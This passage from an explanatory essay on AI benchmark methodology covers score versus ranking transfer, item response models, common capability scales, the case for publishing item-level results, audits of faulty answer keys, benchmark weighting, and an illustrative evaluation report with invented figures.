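| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Forecasting the model's average score for every item would give an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The company could use forecasts based on the ratings to decide which requests a person should check, although on a new benchmark a success gets a higher forecast than a failure only three times out of four. A language model that the researchers had trained on the text of the questions did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks.

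This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence for 18 distinct abilities, because the program could combine the ratings in any way that worked and didn't use the models' ability scores. The results also come from fairly old models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate. For models that write out their reasoning, AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items.

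### Moritz Hardt on rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings often do. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He still considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

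His best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that dominated image-recognition research in the 2010s. Models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet's size but making it as different as they could in other ways. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) lists results on newly collected test images. On one version of the new test, the 13 leading models each lost between 0.5 and 1 point, and none moved by more than one place in the ranking.

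A ranking can stay the same when the scores change, because it contains less information. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one test and 60%, 45% and 30% on a harder one, their ranking is the same on both. A company can use that ranking to choose the best of the three, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

The new dataset can't be too different, either. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested models on datasets of images not collected from the web, such as medical scans and photographs of diseased cassava leaves. For four of these datasets, a model's average accuracy on the other real-world datasets predicted its accuracy better than its ImageNet accuracy did. The paper suggests that most methods that help on ImageNet are still useful for some real-world tasks. But the methods that help on companies' own collections of web images,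 such as making models larger, may be almost entirely different from those that help on the real-world datasets it tested.

Hardt also accepts that rankings of language models are less stable, because developers train them on different and often secret data. One model may do better on a test only because its training included more questions like those on the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured this effect with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. When they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before the test, the average rose to 0.76, or the same order about 88% of the time.

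This supports Hardt's explanation that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. The method needs suitable training questions, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar results on maths benchmarks without them. Still, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. A tiny model and a large one are much easier to rank consistently than two leading products. After the extra training, scores also measure how good a model could become rather than how good it is now. A company that will use a model without further training should test it that way, and the 2026 version of *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* accepts that direct testing remains useful for this purpose.

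Combining several rankings creates another problem, which Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and a leaderboard orders models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join the leaderboard. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth place on that task, its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of places would prevent this, but it would give more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

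### Epoch AI's common scale

Benchmarks also wear out. The best methods now get about 99.87% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), so it can no longer separate good models from better ones. Old and new models therefore often have few tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, join many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

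1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b how steeply scores rise with capability. This has the same form as the two-parameter item response model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose all slopes are 1 and a model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Its capability is one unit above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and one unit below that of the hard one. A newer model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50% is one unit more capable than the first model, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easy benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark.

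The capability scale predicts a measure that doesn't come from the benchmarks. Another project had estimated, for each model, how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these times, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models do better than the common scale in their paper predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, "Claudiness", which is high for models that are strong at code and weak at vision and maths. A company that needs software to read photographs would be misled if it relied on the common scale alone.

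The method uses only the average score on each benchmark, because results for single questions aren't available for many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that the estimates therefore depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions about twice the weight.

Suppose a model scores 73% on a coding benchmark and 27% on a vision benchmark, both with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The best-fitting capability is 0, which corresponds to the average score of 50%. If the coding benchmark is split into two and the model scores 73% on each, the average rises to 58% and the estimated capability to 0.31. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the split alone would raise the estimate by as much as nearly seven months of progress.

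They recommend collecting results for individual questions and adapting the method to use them. Each question could then count equally, whichever benchmark it came from. But MMLU has almost 190 times as many questions as MLE-bench has tasks, so general knowledge would far outweigh machine-learning engineering unless somebody decided how much weight to give each ability.

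## When the average is enough and when item records are needed

The Rasch model, the item response model in which all items have the same discrimination, gives one reason to weight every question equally. Under this model, once we know how many answers were correct, knowing which ones were correct adds no information about ability.

### Why the total can be enough

In the Rasch model, an AI model with ability θ passes item j, whose difficulty is b_j, with probability e^(θ − b_j) / (1 + e^(θ − b_j)). Let x_j be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let t be the number of passes. If the attempts are independent, then

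P(pattern) = e^(θt) · e^(−Σ x_j b_j) / Π (1 + e^(θ − b_j))

P(pattern, given t) = e^(−Σ x_j b_j) / Σ_y e^(−Σ y_j b_j)

The sum over y covers every pattern with t passes. All these patterns share the factor e^(θt) and the same denominator in the first line, so both cancel and θ disappears. Statisticians call t a *sufficient statistic* for ability, because once we know t, the probability of each pattern is the same at every level of ability.

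Suppose a test has two items with difficulties 0 and 1, and a model passes exactly one. The chance that it passed the easier one is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, whether the model is strong or weak. A model that passes only the harder item should therefore get the same ability estimate as one that passes only the easier item, because its failure on the easier item exactly offsets its success on the harder one.

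If the items differ in discrimination, a_j(θ − b_j) replaces θ − b_j, and the first factor becomes e^(θ Σ a_j x_j). The sufficient statistic is then the weighted sum Σ a_j x_j. If five of ten items have a discrimination of 2 and the other five have 0.5, a model that passes only the first five has a weighted sum of 10, and one that passes only the other five has 2.5, although both score 50%. Difficulty doesn't affect the weights. BFI's *Stop Using Test Scores to Measure Test Results* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, wrongly describes item response scores as giving harder questions more weight.

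All of this assumes that the items depend on a single ability. Somebody has to check that assumption, and the check requires item records.

### A test on five million students

The study behind the Chicago brief, *Do Test Scores Misrepresent Test Results?* (Bruhn, Gilraine and colleagues, 2025), is such a check. It used 1.31 billion answers from nearly 5 million Texas students on maths and reading tests between 2012 and 2019. The researchers first proved that one way of combining the answers can be best for every decision only if the answers reflect a single ability.

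Bruhn and colleagues then ranked teachers by *value-added*, which is how much better a teacher's students do than students with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. If there were only one ability, ranking teachers by total score or by any single question should give the same order, apart from noise. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on the question. Students answer each question only once, so for them they had to use groups of questions, and the average correlation was 0.75.

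Noise alone would push these figures below 1. To see how far, the researchers simulated teachers who were each equally good on every question and added realistic noise. The simulated rankings changed much less from question to question than the real ones. The researchers estimate that totals discard 65.6% of the predictable variation in teachers' results and 14.8% of that in students' results.

The estimate for teachers is probably too high as a measure of separate abilities, because it counts any difference in a teacher's effect between questions as lost information. If questions differ in discrimination, a better teacher will raise the pass rate more on some questions than on others, even if there is only one ability. In that case, a weighted total would recover the lost information.

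The predictions of later outcomes are harder to explain away. The researchers trained a prediction program on three quarters of the students and tested it on the rest. It explained 19% more of the variation in high school graduation with the individual answers than with the totals, and 6.5% more of the variation in college attendance. The best way to combine the answers also differed between predicting graduation and predicting college attendance, which shouldn't happen if the answers measured a single ability. If a school system looked for the 5% of teachers who do least for graduation, the totals and the individual answers would give different results about 45% of the time.

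The proof also applies to AI benchmarks. If one company needs a model for formulas and another needs one for macros, the same total score can help both choose only if a single ability underlies both tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug have nearly equal totals but opposite strengths, which suggests that this condition often fails.

The figure of 0.66 doesn't apply to AI models because it concerns teachers, whose closest counterpart in AI is a training recipe. The students' figure of 0.75 is a closer match, but it comes from children in the same school year. Totals probably lose less information in studies that compare tiny AI models with huge ones, and they may lose more in studies that compare a few leading products of similar strength.

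AI researchers also lack millions of test takers and records of what became of them, so they can't learn the best weights the same way. But a model can answer the same question fifty times, which removes the main obstacle Bruhn and colleagues faced with students.

### The argument for releasing item records

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for publishing item-level results as a matter of course. (They are the team behind the OpenEval archive. The simulations of item response models were a separate study, by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues.) Their argument has four premises:

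1. People rely on benchmark scores when they decide whether to deploy or regulate AI, so they need evidence that the scores mean what they appear to mean.
2. Much of this evidence concerns single items, such as whether an item separates strong models from weak ones or whether models can pass it by a shortcut. An average can't provide it.
3. Educational testers have well-tried methods for getting such evidence from item results, and the methods also work for AI.
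4. Researchers rarely publish item results in a consistent form, so others can't repeat or combine their analyses.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. For the third, Jiang and colleagues offer an example from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks. In one task, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to name what Emily fears. The researchers found three groups of items that the same models tended to pass. The groups corresponded to the animal in the correct answer, although the deduction is the same throughout. Some models apparently favour certain animals, perhaps because wolves seem frightening. A model that always answers "wolf" would pass every item with that answer, and its average wouldn't show that it had done so without any deduction.

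Such examples show that item records are useful. But everyone should publish them only if the benefits outweigh the harm, and there are three objections to the claim that they do.

### Leaks, costs and false patterns

If benchmark questions are public, they may end up in training data, so Alon Jacovi and co-authors proposed in 2023 that researchers encrypt benchmark data or restrict access to it. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours the people who already have access. Publishing items also lets developers filter them out of training data and lets outsiders look for signs of a leak. For sensitive items, Jiang and colleagues suggest keeping some back, requiring users to register, or delaying publication. They acknowledge that nobody has established how well these safeguards work.

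The reply is weak against a developer who would rather not filter. But much of the analysis doesn't need the questions. If an evaluator publishes only a table of passes and failures, with numbers in place of questions, others can still compare two models item by item, count flips and estimate discrimination. They need the text only to find out why an item gives odd results. OpenEval's format requires the content of each item, which seems stricter than necessary.

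The second objection is cost. Keeping item records costs an evaluator little, because the marks already exist and ten attempts at 200 items produce only 2,000 of them. A public archive is more expensive, because different testing software stores results differently and somebody has to correct errors. Jiang and colleagues propose conversion tools and shared infrastructure, and accept that an archive needs lasting funding.

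The third objection is that anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find a pattern, even in noise. Suppose the company's 200 requests cover 20 topics with ten requests each, and the model has a 70% chance of passing each request. In a single run, there is a 62% chance that it will pass four or fewer requests on at least one topic. If that topic were pivot tables, someone looking for weaknesses could report that the model is bad at them, even though its chance of passing is the same on every topic.

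Jiang and colleagues don't answer this objection, but the Texas study used the main remedies. The researchers simulated what noise alone would produce, tested all the differences together instead of picking out the largest, and checked predictions on students they had set aside. An AI evaluator can also write new questions on the suspicious topic. The danger is a good reason to choose subgroups before seeing the results, but it doesn't justify keeping the records private, because an evaluator can search private records just as freely and nobody else can check the finding.

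### How item records expose faulty questions

If an item's answer key is wrong, strong models tend to reject the keyed answer while weak ones sometimes pick it by chance, so success on the item falls as ability rises. A simple check is to correlate many models' results on one item with their scores on all the others. A correlation near zero or negative is a warning sign. Jiang and colleagues found many such items in MMLU and far fewer in its successor, MMLU-Pro, although some remained after expert review.

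*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that the average is a sufficient statistic and derives the range in which each item's correlations should then fall. It flags items outside that range for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items were flawed.

The assumption can also lead evaluators to reject good items. In a test of mostly text questions with a few about images, a well-made image question may correlate only weakly with the total score because it measures something else. Deleting it would make the average look more complete than it is.

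Land and Bikel (2026) used a different audit method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks and analysed the 19,164 items on which the models' answers differed enough to be informative. Their item response model includes an upper limit d, the chance that an extremely strong model would match the answer key. They fitted each item once with d = 1, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with d = 0, so that the strongest models almost never match it. They flagged the item if the second version fitted better.

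Of the 874 flagged items, 81%, or about 708, turned out on inspection to have a wrong answer key or no single best answer. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a single best answer had a wrong key. For one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked correct was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors were carried over unchanged from older benchmarks or came from automatic rules that gave credit for an answer's format.

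Only 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items were wrong or disputable, but that still means the audit missed roughly 550. It found a little over half of all the faulty items.

"On inspection" mostly means that GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against the answer key. People reviewed only the top of the list. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but strong models may all make the same mistake, in which case the method flags a correct key and an AI inspector may agree. Land and Bikel found signs of this in GPQA-Diamond, whose questions experts had checked carefully. The method flagged six of 165 questions, apparently because strong models had converged on a tempting wrong answer.

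Which items get flagged also depends on which models are tested. Hu, Liang and colleagues (*Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, September 2026) gave sets of six models 20 attempts per item and flagged items on which success didn't rise with the models' overall performance. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K with one set and 28.1% with another. Their threshold allows up to 5% of sound items to be flagged by chance, so chance could explain the whole 3.8%. They flagged 48–58% of GPQA. It is more likely that the models' ranking changes from question to question than that half of an expert-written test is faulty. A flag is therefore a reason for someone to read the item, as Hu and colleagues intend, rather than to delete it.

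Results on faulty items can also give clues about how a model was developed. On preference benchmarks, one highly ranked model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the items the audit had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. In the average, each of these agreements counts as a success.

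### Equal weights are a choice

Even if every item is sound, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary average treats all items as equally valuable. Developers put their effort where the published score will rise most, so the weights influence what future models can do.

They model this as a game between a benchmark designer, who chooses the weights, and a developer, who responds to them. For a single item, the best weight is

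v = x·w / (x + r·s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how much performance improves for a given effort, s is the variance of the result due to noise, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. Without noise, the weight equals the value. If r·s equals x, the weight falls to half the value, because a developer has little reason to invest in an item when noise may hide the improvement. With several items, the formula also accounts for training that improves more than one of them.

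Haupt and colleagues then estimated these quantities for a standard collection of benchmarks. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. By this measure, every mathematics item was worth less than at least one general-knowledge item. Noise from luck in training affected results much more on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, than on MMLU. For about half the items, the most efficient way to improve was to train on more worked examples, so equal weights may draw effort towards that kind of training.

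These results are too narrow to set the weights for a real leaderboard. The survey leaves out consumers, students and scientists, and the estimates of improvability and noise come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters. The researchers don't calculate a final set of weights. But under their formula, an equal-weight average is the best target for developers only if value, improvability and noise happen to balance out across the items.

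Different purposes call for different weights. Benton (2018), in *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection*, notes that whether a new way of combining items can make a test more reliable is one of the oldest questions in educational assessment. Weighting items by their discrimination works well for measuring a single ability. But an item that every model fails has no discrimination, so it gets no weight, even though it may be the one a company cares about most. Nielsen (2018), in *Test Items, Outcomes, and Achievement Gaps*, weighted school test questions by how well they predicted outcomes such as earnings. This ranked students differently from standard scores and usually widened the estimated gaps between groups.

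Readers who have item records can apply their own weights. In the support-log example, the average of 70% came from 90% on formulas and 40% on macros. A company that expects equal numbers of each would need those two scores to calculate its own average of 65%.

### A model report

Here is how the company might report an evaluation on 200 requests from its support log. The figures are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
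|---|---|
| Intended claim | The model handles about 70% of requests like those in last year's log |
| Claims not made | A 70% chance on any particular request; skill with spreadsheets in general |
| Items | 200, drawn at random from the log |
| Attempts | 10 per item, 2,000 in total |
| Setup | One prompt and one scaffold; a program compares each file with a correct version |
| Pass rate | 70.0% |
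| 95% interval, these 200 requests | 68.7–71.3% |
| 95% interval, similar requests | 64.9–75.1% |
| Check of the answer key | A person read all 24 items that the model never passed and found no errors |
| Item records | Marks for all 2,000 attempts; customers' texts withheld |

The second interval is the one that matches the intended claim, because it also allows for luck in the choice of requests.

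The report then gives the distribution of the item results:

| Passes out of 10 | Requests |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86 |
| 7–9 | 47 |
| 4–6 | 22 |
| 1–3 | 21 |
| 0 | 24 |

A second try is likely to help with many of the 90 requests in the middle rows, but probably not with the 24 in the last row. The 86 requests in the first row passed all ten attempts, which is compatible with a success probability as low as 72%, so the company should run more attempts on them before letting the model handle them unsupervised. It can also reuse the ten results per request to look for reliable changes in the next version, although it will detect only large ones.

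Before the run, the company had written down two subgroup checks:

| Subgroup | Requests | Pass rate | 95% interval, similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 120 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Macros | 80 | 40% | 32–48% |

The second check compared departments. Finance requests had a pass rate of 85%, well above the average, but 35 of the 40 were about formulas. Given the pass rates for the two topics, the expected rate for this mix is 84%, so the department itself seems to make no difference.

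After the run, an employee noticed that the model had passed only 45% of attempts at ten requests with password-protected files. The report lists this separately as an unplanned finding, along with the number of other subgroups the employee looked at. The company will draw 40 new requests of this kind from the log and test them before it changes how it handles such files.
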